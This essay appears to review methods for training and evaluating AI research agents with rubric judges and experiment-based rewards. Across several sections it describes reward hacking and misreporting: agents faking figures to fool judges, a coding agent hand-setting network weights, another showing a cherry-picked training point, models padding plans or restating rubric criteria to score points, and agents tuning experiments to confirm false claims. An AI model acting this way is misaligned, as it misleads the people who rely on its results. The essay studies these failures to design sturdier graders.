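| Average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Faking a figure works only if the judge misses it, and training then reinforces the fake more strongly than an honest attempt. The judge therefore needs the workspace and the record of the agent's steps as well as the figure.

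A judge can also give the same attempt different scores on different occasions. This matters for GRPO, which learns from differences within a group. If the true quality of the attempts in a group has a standard deviation of q, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of s, averaging m independent scores leaves

share of the variance due to noise = (s²/m) / (q² + s²/m)

If q and s are equal, noise makes up half the variance with one score, a quarter with three and a ninth with eight. Falck and colleagues averaged three scores per attempt in the later stages of training. They also tested a simpler judge that used the same model but one general prompt for every task. It needed eight scores to reduce the noise to the level the rubric judge reached with three.

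### Credit for individual turns

Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. A task author can rarely say in advance which steps deserve more, but a judge can estimate which ones mattered by reading the finished attempt.

In Replica, the judge therefore also gives a weight to each turn, meaning one message from the agent together with its tool calls. The software rescales these weights so that

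Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where uₖ is the weight of turn k and nₖ is the number of tokens in it. Each token's advantage is then multiplied by the weight of its turn.

For example, an attempt might have an advantage of +1 and three turns. The agent reads the paper (200 tokens), designs the experiment (300 tokens) and formats the figure (500 tokens), and the judge gives these turns raw weights of 1, 4 and 1. The weighted total is 200 + 1,200 + 500 = 1,900, but the attempt has 1,000 tokens, so the software multiplies every weight by 1,000/1,900 to keep the total advantage over the whole attempt the same. Tokens in the design turn then get an advantage of +2.11, and all others get +0.53.

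The same weights apply when an attempt scores below average. With an advantage of −1, the design turn would get −2.11. For these attempts, the judge must therefore give high weights to the turns that caused the low score. If it gave high weights to the best parts of a bad attempt, training would discourage those parts.

Falck and colleagues examined the weights of 577,585 turns and found that the judge gave more credit to the early and middle parts of an attempt, and to turns in which the agent delegated work to its coding tool. To test whether the weights helped, the researchers ran a late stage of training without them. The average reward collapsed after about 50 steps, but kept rising in the run with weights. This is a single comparison from one starting point, and the first 489 training steps had used equal credit without such a collapse. The evidence therefore better supports using turn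 weights to stabilize this late stage, when attempts lasted an hour, than treating them as a general requirement.

### Training Faraday to direct a larger model

The trained agent, Faraday, is based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It is instructed not to write code. It plans the experiments, assigns the programming to Codex in small pieces, inspects the results and decides what to do next. For the final part of training and for the evaluation, Codex runs on GPT-5.5, a far larger model with an estimated 5 trillion parameters. Training changes only Faraday, so the reward mostly trains planning and supervision.

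Each training step used ten tasks with eight attempts at each. For the first 382 steps, attempts lasted 30 minutes and Codex ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini. Later attempts lasted an hour and used GPT-5.5. Training ended at step 659, after roughly 53,000 attempts. A version of the model that had to write its own code scored lower at the same number of steps, even with twice the time per attempt. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

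Falck and colleagues then compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Every agent had eight attempts per task, the same one-hour limit and the same hardware. Faraday's average score was higher than both competitors' on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the AI-for-science tasks.

The 73% comes from the training tasks. Faraday had practised each of them about 27 times, with eight attempts each time, so this figure mainly shows that the training worked. The 60% is better evidence of a general skill. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. However, Faraday scored on average only 6% higher than Claude and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 on the test tasks.

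Access to GPT-5.5 can't explain the lead, because the untrained Qwen model had the same tool and scored lowest of all the agents. To test whether better instructions could explain it, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times, using the earlier attempts and the judge's comments on them. The final prompt contained detailed advice, such as not to submit with more than about five of the 60 minutes left, but improved the score only slightly. This rules out a quick fix by prompting, but a longer search might still find a prompt that closes the gap, since this one used 1,920 attempts, less than 4% of the number in Faraday's training.

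Falck and colleagues also compared individual attempts by hand. In another task from the LSTM paper, the network at first failed to learn, and Codex tried to set its weights manually to get the desired output. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly. When GPT-5.5 worked alone, it steered the network towards the right behaviour and then chose a favourable point in training to show. These cases suggest Faraday has become a more careful researcher, but they looked for them among the tasks where its lead was largest. Over all the training tasks, Faraday only matched Claude on implementation and honesty. Its advantage came from doing more experimental work, supporting the claim better and producing a figure closer to the paper's.

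### Altered and larger tasks

Published results may be in a model's training data, so Falck and colleagues also tried tasks whose answers no paper contains. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote one figure from each of ten papers in two ways. One version kept the claim but changed the dataset, for instance from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of these 20 tasks.

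The result is impressive for the changed datasets but harder to interpret for the changed claims. One original paper shows that leaving out a correction step in Adam, a common training algorithm, can make training unstable. The altered paper claims the step is unnecessary. If the original finding is right, a careful experiment should contradict the altered figure, and an agent could score better by finding settings where the false claim appears to hold. The rubric may reward an honest report of the contradiction, but Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge on altered tasks.

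Ordinary papers can cause the same problem, because some published results don't replicate. Replica mostly avoids this by using well-known and highly cited papers. With thousands of less established papers, an agent that correctly fails to find an effect could score lower than one that adjusts its experiment until the effect appears. Training would then teach agents to confirm what they have read. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that can recognize when a result doesn't replicate.

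They also tried eight larger tasks, with up to eight hours and eight B300 GPUs. Faraday had a higher average score than Claude and beat it on five of the eight. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and if the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Faraday would occur 36% of the time. The experiment shows that Faraday can still work at this scale, but gives little evidence about whether it is better than Claude there.

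### How well the judge agrees with people

All of these scores are only as reliable as the judge's assessments. Falck and colleagues asked 19 people with PhDs or in PhD programmes to rank six attempts at the same figure, without knowing which agent had made each one. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties.

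| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| Human with another human | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with humans | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge with humans | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge ordered about 60% of pairs the same way a human did, compared with 50% for guessing. Humans agreed with each other on only 65%, so even a good judge could hardly have scored much higher. The choice of tasks also lowered agreement, because Falck and colleagues picked ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, and when the judges order a pair differently, at least one must contradict the human. Agreement may well be higher on typical tasks, but the study didn't measure it.

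The study tested which judge is closer to human opinion, but the result was inconclusive. On pairs where the judges disagreed, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.109). The case for the rubric judge therefore rests mainly on its consistency, which makes training more stable. But a consistent judge can still be biased. If it favored long write-ups, for example, it would push the model toward them every time, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts.

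PaperBench's F1 score of 0.83 looks much better, but its judge only has to decide whether an attempt meets one narrow requirement, while the people in the Replica study had to assess whole attempts. Narrow requirements probably make agreement easier, but they take several weeks' work per paper.

In a second study, 11 people ranked one attempt each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. But Falck and colleagues had selected only attempts where the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both competitors. The study therefore shows that people usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday well ahead. It doesn't show whether they prefer Faraday overall. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a larger study with randomly chosen tasks.

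### When the training judge also scores the evaluation

Faraday trained on scores from the same judge that later compared it with Claude and GPT-5.5. Neither competitor had trained with this judge, so part of Faraday's lead may come from learning what this judge scores highly. Hiding the rubric makes it harder for Faraday to target particular criteria, but the same five dimensions apply to every task, and a model could learn what earns points on them over some 53,000 scored attempts. The new test papers don't remove this doubt, since a habit that raises scores on machine-learning papers would probably raise them on weather papers too.

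GPT-5.5 is the judge, the model that writes Faraday's code and one of the competitors. A model may favour its own work when it is the judge. This could affect the comparison between Faraday and Claude, the strongest competitor, although any such bias wasn't strong enough to put GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude. It matters less for the comparison between Faraday and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 wrote the code for both.

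A shared blind spot seems to me the more serious problem for training.

If GPT-5.5 overlooks a certain kind of error when it writes code, it may also overlook that error when it judges the attempt. Faraday would then get no reward for catching the error, even though catching its coding tool's errors is a large part of its job.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the judge. Falck and colleagues showed four replications to researchers who wrote the original papers. These researchers praised one replication for following an equation in the paper more closely and another for its clever design. They also criticized a test problem that was probably too easy and code that was convoluted. Four replications are too few to settle the comparison between agents. Scoring the existing attempts again with a judge from another developer would be an easy check, and having people rank randomly chosen attempts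 would be a stronger one.

*PAPERBENCHX* has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scores all ten configurations, including its own. But experts wrote and checked the criteria, programs check whatever they can test directly, and the benchmark isn't used to train the agents it compares. A buyer of replication tasks could also separate training from testing by using one judge for training and a different one, with separately written rubrics, for the final test.

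### Replication through a harness, without training

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) tried to get better replications from an existing coding agent without changing its weights. They had seen agents stop after part of a paper, lose track of what remained and count copied figures as results, so they created a set of instructions, files and checks that the agent has to work through.

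The agent first lists the paper's claims as targets and decides what evidence would be enough for each, then works on one target at a time. To mark a target as matched, it needs a recorded run, a link from the output to the code and settings that produced it, a comparison with the paper and a place in the final report. Programs check these records and compare files to detect figures copied from the paper. The agent can finish only when every target has passed.

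In 12 runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets. One of the papers, on neural networks that solve physics equations, is also among Replica's test papers. The agent chose both the targets and the rules for accepting its results, so the perfect score doesn't mean that this method works better than Faraday. Repeated runs on the same paper differed in how the agent divided it into targets, which rules it used and how closely its numbers matched the original.

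The method could help a person who wants to replicate a paper and can inspect the records afterwards. "All targets matched" would not work as a training reward. If every attempt passes, GRPO has no differences to learn from, and if some fail, the easiest way for the agent to raise its reward is to choose fewer targets or looser rules. The records would still be useful in a training environment, since a judge with ten minutes could trace each claim to the run behind it. The task's author would have to fix the targets and the acceptance rules before the agent starts, as PaperBench does with its rubrics.

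## Research-planning and experiment-design tasks

Faraday's judge could inspect code and logs, but the judge in a planning task has only the text, because nobody runs the experiment. Training on these tasks requires many realistic research goals and a way to tell good plans from poor ones without testing them. Published papers can supply both, since each describes a problem and a solution. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Prime Intellect's head of applied research calls this approach "working backwards" (Brown, 2026). The builder starts from a known solution, removes it and asks the model to find it.

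### From a paper to a goal and a rubric

Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta used this approach to train a model to write research plans (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). Llama 4 Maverick picks up to three insights from a paper. For each one, it writes a research goal describing the situation before anyone had the insight, 15 criteria that a valid plan must meet, and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best candidate from each paper. The machine-learning collection contains 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper.

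The model in training sees only the goal. Its grader is a frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the rubric and the reference solution. The copy is no better at research, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, which require it to be specific, justified and cost-efficient, among other things. The reward is

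reward = criteria met / all criteria − penalty

where the penalty is 1 for a plan of more than 750 words or in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans grew much longer in early training runs. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each criterion.

A smaller model scored 29.7% when trained with both the paper-specific criteria and the guidelines, 20.9% without the criteria, and 19.8% without the guidelines. Training the small model to imitate the reference solutions instead lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%.

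Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the original model and the trained model for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. They found it sounder in 72.5% and more likely to lead to good results in 73.4%, but clearer in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%.

The grader probably contributed to the loss of feasibility. As training went on, its ratings of the plans' cost-efficiency rose, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged, and the plans began to include unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. A laboratory training its strongest model would have no stronger grader to compare against, so it would need human experts for this check.

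### Scoring by restating the question

One of Goel and colleagues' goals requires a fully automated method for improving the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The method has to work for many tools and update the documentation repeatedly. The first five of the ten rubric criteria cover these and other properties that are already in the goal, so a plan could meet half the rubric by paraphrasing the goal if the grader is lenient.

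*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash the questions and rubrics from several datasets and asking which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The share was 31.3% for Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals, 34.1% for their goals from recent preprints, and 3.7% for PaperGym's own training set.

An inferable criterion can still be a good one. A plan has to respect the researcher's constraints, and the experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated 84% of the criteria as necessary or better. The guidelines also tell the grader to reject a plan that claims to meet a requirement without explaining how.

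Such a criterion also affects training only when some plans in a GRPO group meet it and others don't. If the grader accepts plans that only restate the requirement, the model learns to restate requirements.

### How PaperGym builds its rubrics

PaperGym's main remedy is to write the question and the answer from different parts of the paper. A language model summarizes the paper's research goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out numerical results. It then writes the question from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experimental design.

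DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafts two lists of ten yes-or-no criteria, one from the question alone and one from the question and the reference answer. Each criterion must test a single point that a judge can check without running the experiment. The model then merges the lists, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by importance to the reference answer and keeps the top ten. About 64% of the final criteria concern the method and 36% the experiments.

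PaperGym also includes two test sets. The task in PaperGym-Innov is to propose a method, while PaperGym-Design provides the method and the task is to design an experiment to test it. The model that writes PaperGym-Design's rubrics is also instructed to replace any criterion that someone could predict from the task alone, and not to use criteria that any competent design would meet, such as including baseline comparisons.

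*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for agents that write research reports with citations. It derives the question and the rubric from the same tree of sub-questions and documents, so the judge scores only what the question asks for. A second model then keeps, revises or drops each question and rubric pair. This works for reports because many criteria require facts from the documents, which an agent can't supply by restating the question.

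PaperGym's separation also has a drawback. If nobody could predict a criterion from the question, a good researcher who has read only the question may not meet it. Suppose a paper reduces a model's memory use by compressing its weights. A plan that saves as much memory by removing layers would fail every criterion about compression. GPT-5.1 scores only 36.6% on PaperGym-Innov, and it may have lost some points for reasonable plans that differ from the paper's. A model trained on such criteria partly learns to guess the paper's method.

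### Training with the rubric twice

Wang and colleagues first use the rubric for on-policy self-distillation. The model writes a plan without seeing the rubric. The same model then gets the rubric in its prompt and estimates the probability of each possible next token at every point in that plan. Training moves the estimates made without the rubric towards those made with it, so the model gets feedback on every token instead of one score per plan.

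GRPO follows, with eight plans per question and

reward = 0.7 × share of specific criteria met + 0.3 × share of general criteria met

For example, a plan that meets four of the ten specific criteria and six of the seven general ones scores 0.54. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plans, but the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, requires a larger model as its grader.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on about 10,000 computer-science questions. The scores are percentages, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded every answer.

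| Test | Untrained | Self-distillation only | GRPO only | Both | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperGym-Innov | 18.7 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 36.6 |
| PaperGym-Design | 17.0 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 34.1 |
| Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals | 20.3 | 23.2 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 61.7 |
| Average of all five tests | 33.7 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 54.5 |

Combining the two stages in this order worked better than using either alone or reversing them. The trained model is still far behind the strongest general models. It narrowly beats the much larger Kimi K2.6 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions (73.5% against 73.2%), but Kimi averages 51.6% over the five tests.

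These gains don't show that reducing leakage caused them. Wang and colleagues' most direct comparison of training data used three versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on PaperGym wrote the best plan in 58.1% of cases, compared with 28.2% for one trained on another rubric dataset, RubricHub Science, and 13.7% for the untrained model. But both trained versions used only self-distillation, which doesn't use the rubric as a reward, so paraphrasing the question isn't rewarded. The datasets also differ in ways other than leakage. In a separate test, again with self-distillation only, criteria drafted from the question alone worked slightly better than criteria drafted with the reference answer. A direct test would train two models with GRPO on the same questions, one with leaky criteria and one without, and have people compare the plans.

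Wang and colleagues also found that GRPO made some aspects of the plans worse. They had language models compare plans from the trained and untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the language models preferred the trained model's plans.

| Aspect | After self-distillation | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Goal alignment | 66.0% | 71.1% |
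| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Execution quality | 71.9% | 66.3% |

They attribute the declines to reward hacking. The model wrote longer answers to match more criteria, and the added complexity made the plans worse in other respects. Reducing leakage therefore doesn't stop a model from earning points by covering more topics.

### A plan that meets the wording

The following example is illustrative. The research question is: "A language model loses some of its old skills when it is fine-tuned on a new task. Propose a way to reduce this forgetting without storing the old training data." The rubric has three criteria:

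1. The method stores no data from the old tasks.
2. The plan measures performance on the old tasks before and after fine-tuning.
3. The plan controls for the possibility that the model forgets less only because it learns less of the new task.

Suppose the agent writes: "Our adaptive retention method stores no old data. We will measure performance on the old tasks before and after fine-tuning, and we will control for reduced learning of the new task." A lenient judge could give this plan full marks, although it describes neither a method nor a control. A plan that explains a workable method but overlooks the third point would get two out of three, so GRPO would reward the empty plan more.

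The third criterion matters most because slowing down training would reduce forgetting without solving the problem. A better version would be "The plan specifies how to compare forgetting under the new method and under ordinary fine-tuning when both perform equally well on the new task." The empty plan fails this because it includes no such comparison. The criterion still allows different designs, such as stopping both runs at the same accuracy or plotting old-task against new-task accuracy for several learning rates. The rubric also needs a criterion requiring the plan to explain how the method changes training, since the plan could otherwise add the comparison and still propose nothing.

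In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found similar errors when they trained models on medical and science questions. They counted a point as wrongly awarded if three stronger judges all rejected it. In 33% of these cases, the training judge had accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. In 21%, it had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly earned points that were wrongly awarded rose from 39% to 65% during training on the medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

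A better judge solved only part of the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A rubric that mostly lists things to include will probably reward such padding even if the judge makes no mistakes. Brown recommends small training runs while the environment is being developed, because some problems appear only once a model trains on it.

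### Tasks that run the experiment

A closed-loop task requires the agent to propose an idea, implement it and measure the result. *ResearchGym* justifies using such tasks by arguing that superficial novelty can fool a language-model judge, and that the judge's scores correlate poorly with the results when someone carries out the idea. It takes this evidence from earlier studies and doesn't test a judge itself. *1GC-7RC* (2026) raises a similar concern about judges, describing one judge-scored research benchmark as closer to automated paper review than to a measurement of performance.

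Its five tasks come from 2025 conference papers, which the researchers selected from 1,387 candidates. Each task keeps the paper's data, baselines and evaluation scripts but removes the new method. The agent must invent a method and try to beat the strongest baseline. To check the set-up, the researchers put the original methods back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations.

An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks on average. In the successful attempt, the task was to explain a model's predictions on time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one of the task's two measures, compared with 0.463 for the published method. On the other measure, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

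In further attempts, the researchers told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. It still didn't beat the baselines, which suggests that a lack of good ideas wasn't its main problem. One of the ideas was to train a reinforcement-learning agent partly on artificial experience from a generative model. The agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and the final score was 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. A judge that graded only the plan could have given it a high score.

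GPT-5 was released in 2025, and newer agents probably make fewer implementation errors. As execution improves, the choice of idea should matter more. The agent's ideas in *ResearchGym* also lacked variety. In more than 20 attempts at a task on learning without forgetting, it always combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing important parameters, although it gave the methods different names.

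*ResearchGym*'s tasks were too hard for training smaller models. If the model were rewarded only for beating the baseline and had a 1 in 15 chance of doing so on each attempt, 58% of GRPO groups of eight attempts would contain no success and provide no training signal.

### What the missing experiment costs

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, using measured experimental results as the reward. The model describes each idea in plain language, and a separate coding model implements it. In one environment, the task is to find better ways to train a small model on mathematics. The other environment is based on the NanoGPT speedrun.

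Testing every idea takes a lot of compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that each batch needed 256 GPUs in the mathematics environment and 1,024 in the speedrun environment. Speedrun experiments last 25 minutes, so one batch takes about 427 GPU-hours. By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained each of their planning models on four GPUs.

Training on the measured reward improved the average result but not the best one, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. This is partly because an idea gets zero if its code fails. Suppose an ambitious idea reaches 60% accuracy but runs only half the time, while a small adjustment always runs and reaches 50%. Their average rewards are 30% and 50%, so training favours the adjustment, even though a researcher looking for the best method would prefer the ambitious idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar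 narrowing in research agents that repeatedly edit code. These agents settle on changes that reliably improve the metric, even when the changes don't really improve the system.

Si and colleagues had more success when they left the proposing model's weights unchanged and showed it the results of earlier ideas. Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy in the mathematics environment from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a Stanford class (68.8%). In the speedrun environment, it cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still far behind the human record of about two minutes.

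Plan-only tasks are still the practical choice where experiments are slow, expensive or unethical, as in much of medicine. They can teach a model to respect constraints, propose controls and consider other explanations. In Goel and colleagues' automated evaluation, training on medical papers also improved plans for machine-learning goals by 15%, so some of what a model learns seems to carry over between fields. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that combines several trained planning roles, also produces only a proposal, which it scores using criteria from peer review.

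But a plan-only reward can't correct a mistaken belief that the judge and the model share. If both expect a method to work and it doesn't, the model gets the same reward as if it did. Si and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' ideas looked convincing to expert reviewers but proved ineffective when researchers carried them out. So although Goel and colleagues found that experts expected better results from the trained model's plans, this is weak evidence that the plans would work.

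A builder could train mostly on plans and run the experiments for a small random sample of them. If highly rated plans did no better than the others, the builder would need to revise the rubric before training further. The implementation failures in *ResearchGym* complicate this check, because a coding error can make a good idea fail. Each tested plan would therefore need a competent implementation or several attempts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) suggests developing models that predict how ideas will perform and using their predictions as rewards. Such a model would be least reliable for ideas unlike those already tested, so the builder would have to keep running new experiments.

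## Producing environments automatically from papers and datasets

Building research tasks by hand is slow, as with PaperBench's rubrics, and training uses up tasks much faster than people can build them. Falck and colleagues automated figure redaction, but Faraday still repeated each of its training tasks many times. Li and colleagues point out that hand-built environments also cover few situations. A model that keeps seeing the same problems may learn what works on them instead of how to do research.

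A task builder has to find a problem worth solving, write a grader that scores solutions correctly, and make sure a better solution exists. A published paper helps with all three because it contains a question, a method and a measured result. A public dataset helps less, since someone still has to think of a question.

### How RSI-Forge turns a paper into a task

*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for producing environments from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and environments to AI developers. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. Each environment contains instructions, a weak but working starting solution, code that generates the data, and a grader. The solver, the agent that attempts the finished task, tries to improve the starting solution and can test its changes on a development set. A held-out test then determines its score.

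Three agents build each environment. In the main run, all three were Claude Opus 5, working in separate sessions with different information.

| Agent | Job | Gets | Doesn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Creates the task, data and grader | The paper | (no restriction described) |
| Reproducer | Implements the paper's method again | The paper, instructions, development data, grader | The author's version of the method, the construction history, the test data, the target score |
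| Reviewer | Looks for errors and requests repairs | Instructions, code, results of the checks, reproduction report | The author's session |
| Solver | Attempts the finished task | Instructions, starting solution, development data, grader | The paper, the reproduced method, the test data |

The author goes first and also implements the paper's method as a preliminary check. Scripts then test whether the parts run and whether score differences exceed the variation between repeated evaluations. The reviewer checks that the instructions make sense on their own and that the grader measures the stated goal. It also checks that the test cases differ from the development cases in some stated way, such as different simulation settings, because a random split isn't enough.

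The reproducer starts only after that. It submits its code through the same interface and under the same compute limit as a solver, and its score on the held-out test becomes the reproduced baseline. If the instructions leave out something that only the author knows, the reproducer is likely to run into trouble, just as a solver would. If it beats the starting solution, that solution can be improved. Its score is also a fairer reference than the number in the paper, because the paper's number comes from a different set-up.

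However, the reproducer only has to beat the starting solution, not match the paper's result, so a poor reproduction can pass. It is also the same model as the author agent, so it may misread the paper in the same way. Wang, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that running the agents in separate sessions doesn't make their errors independent.

### Which papers qualify

A paper has to meet six criteria before construction begins:

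- it has a numerical objective, and it is clear whether higher or lower is better;
- it reports a measured baseline;
- a deterministic script can compute the metric;
- the method fits the compute budget;
- there is measurable room for improvement;
- the licence permits redistribution.

The task must also rank all solutions on a single scale. A paper about the trade-off between speed and accuracy qualifies only if the task fixes one of them as a constraint.

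These criteria exclude papers that explain why a method works, propose a new question or need a large cluster, which limits what an agent can practise. The pipeline can produce many more tasks of the kind described earlier, which have a measured result, but it cannot produce tasks in which the agent has to decide what to measure.

The team screened 10,800 papers, all from 2026, and found 2,117 eligible. They stopped at 180 accepted environments, after the pipeline had attempted 213 papers. Of the 33 that failed, 14 did so at the design stage, one at the build stage, nine at independent reproduction and nine in the final end-to-end test. If the 85% success rate held for every eligible paper, the pipeline would produce about 1,800 environments, but the team warns against using these counts to estimate that yield.

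The 180 environments cover 18 fields, including robotics (14), life sciences (13) and quantitative finance (7). Only six are in machine learning, despite the pipeline's name. A laboratory that wants an automated AI researcher would have to use more machine-learning papers as sources, or hope that practice in other fields improves performance in machine learning.

### Repairs and costs

Of the accepted environments, 79% needed at least one repair. The author can attempt up to three repairs per stage. Repairs were most common during design (53% of environments) and building (45%), but about a fifth of the environments also needed one at reproduction or in the final test. A model labelled the defects in the repair records, and a single passage could have several labels.

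| Defect | Share of repair passages |
|---|---|
| A check couldn't detect the failure it was there to catch | 66% |
| The instructions were wrong or incomplete | 63% |
| A check inspected a different copy of the code | 54% |
| A solver could gain points without doing the intended work | 37% |

A faulty check is easy to miss because it produces no error message. Suppose a check should reject solutions that exceed a time limit, but it times the starting solution's file instead of the submitted one. It passes every time, so the log looks normal even though the limit isn't enforced. A model in training would probably learn to exploit this, since slow solutions would keep earning high scores. A builder can find the fault before training by submitting a solution that deliberately exceeds the limit.

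The median environment took 170 million tokens to build, but 99.6% of the input tokens were text that the model had already processed and could reload from a cache, which lowered the cost. The author typically used 82% of the tokens, the reviewer 14% and the reproducer 3%, so independent reproduction adds little to the cost.

### Scoring a weather-estimation task

In one environment, the solver has to estimate the state of a simulated weather system from a few simulated states and noisy observations of half the variables. It can practise on 160 cases and is tested on 324 others from different simulation conditions. The starting solution has a mean error of 1.786, and the reproduction of the paper's method has a mean error of 1.390.

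The author also sets a target, in this case an error of 1.156. A target can be a theoretical bound or the result of an idealized solution that uses information the solver doesn't have, so it may be unattainable. For a solution with error v, a starting error w and a target u, the normalized score is

score = (v − w) / (u − w)

The reproduced method therefore scores (1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786) = −0.396 / −0.630 = 0.629. A solver with an error of 1.300 would score 0.77 and beat the paper's method, while one that raised the error to 1.900 would score −0.18.

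This scale lets readers compare tasks, but a 0.6 may be harder to reach on one task than on another, because each task's author chooses its target. The choice doesn't affect standard GRPO, where any rescaling of the rewards cancels out. It does matter in variants that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, where a distant target shrinks every advantage, and wherever a builder counts scores above some threshold as successes.

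A model judge gives any submission that breaks the task's rules a score of zero, the same score as the starting solution. Unless the builder sets negative scores to zero, a submission that breaks the rules would score higher than an honest attempt that slightly increased the error.

### Where experts were stricter than models

Wang, Yi and colleagues had 90 of the environments reviewed, each by one person with a doctorate in the relevant field. Three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash) rated the same environments from 1 to 5 on the same nine qualities. The table shows five of these qualities and the overall average.

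| Quality | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Room above the starting solution | 4.81 | 4.89 |
| Score separates better from worse attempts | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Resistance to shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Faithfulness to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| One idea can't exhaust the task | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Average of all nine | 4.24 | 4.54 |

The experts' comments explain some of the low ratings. In one task, a search method that came with the environment covered about 69% of the distance to the target in five minutes of processor time. In another, the solver could see how the test cases were defined and could have written a separate rule for each type. A third was supposed to be about how brain recordings relate to sounds and text, but it used small synthetic arrays instead of real recordings. The expert gave it 2 for faithfulness, while the models gave it 4.5 on average.

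The comparison isn't entirely even, because only the experts saw the solvers' scores. Each environment had only one expert, so the comparison also can't measure how much experts would disagree.

Opus 5 doesn't seem to have favoured its own environments when rating them. The team built 30 more environments with GPT-5.6 Sol as author, reproducer and reviewer. Opus 5 rated its own environments 0.12 points higher than these, but GPT-5.6 Sol also rated the Opus environments higher, by 0.13 points. The models' leniency seems to be general, which makes it harder to remove by changing the judge.

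Tasks that one idea can exhaust are a problem for training. Once the model has found the idea, all attempts in a GRPO group score almost the same, and training mostly rewards random variation. The same three models gave RSI-Forge a low rating on this point (3.98) and rated 34 tasks from RSI-Exam, a benchmark built by hand, higher (4.41). They rated RSI-Forge higher for resistance to shortcuts (4.67 against 3.92), but this is one of the qualities they rated more generously than the experts did.

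### Three successive attempts

To see whether the environments allow continued progress, the team ran four models on 120 of them. Each model had three sessions per environment, each up to an hour long. A new session started with an empty conversation but kept the previous session's solution, saved versions, experiment log and notes. The study did not train any model weights, so "self-improvement" here means that the solution got better.

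| Model | Median score, session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.673 | 0.747 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.647 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.129 | 0.277 | 0.332 |

The three stronger models made most of their progress in the first session. In 84% of the environments, at least one model improved by 0.01 or more after that. The later sessions also gave the models more time, and the study can't separate the effect of that time from the benefit of the inherited notes.

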